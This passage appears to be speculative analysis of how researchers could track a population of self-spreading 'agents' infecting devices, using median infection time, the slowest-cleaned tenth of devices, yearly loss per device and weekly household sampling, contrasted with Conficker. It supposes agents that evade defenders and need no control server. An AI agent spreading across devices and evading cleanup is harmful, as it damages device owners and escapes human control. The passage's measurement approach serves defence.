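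The most useful quantity to track would be the median time a device stays infected. If an infected device is equally likely to be cleaned on any day, the median is about 69% of the average, so the earlier threshold of 5.8 days on average corresponds to a median of four days. A median that fell below four days and stayed there would point to decline, unless agents had also learned to spread faster. A steady median of a few weeks would fit a plateau. A median that rose with each new generation of agents would point to better evasion or to fatigue among defenders.

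The median time that devices stay infected can mislead if cleaning is very uneven. If owners clean 60% of infected devices within two days and never clean the other 40%, the median is under two days, but the neglected devices could sustain the population for years. Researchers would therefore also have to report how long infections last in the tenth of devices that take longest to clean.

Judging whether each agent is doing more damage also requires the yearly loss per infected device, which infection times don't measure. If the number of infected devices stayed at two million while the yearly loss attributed to them rose from $100 million to $300 million, the loss per device would triple from $50 to $150. The burden would then be compounding even though the number of infected devices stayed flat.

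Both measures would be harder to collect than they were for Conficker, whose infected machines kept contacting addresses that researchers controlled. Agents that don't need a control server wouldn't do this. Internet providers could instead check a random sample of consenting households every week, which would also cover devices whose owners don't suspect an infection.
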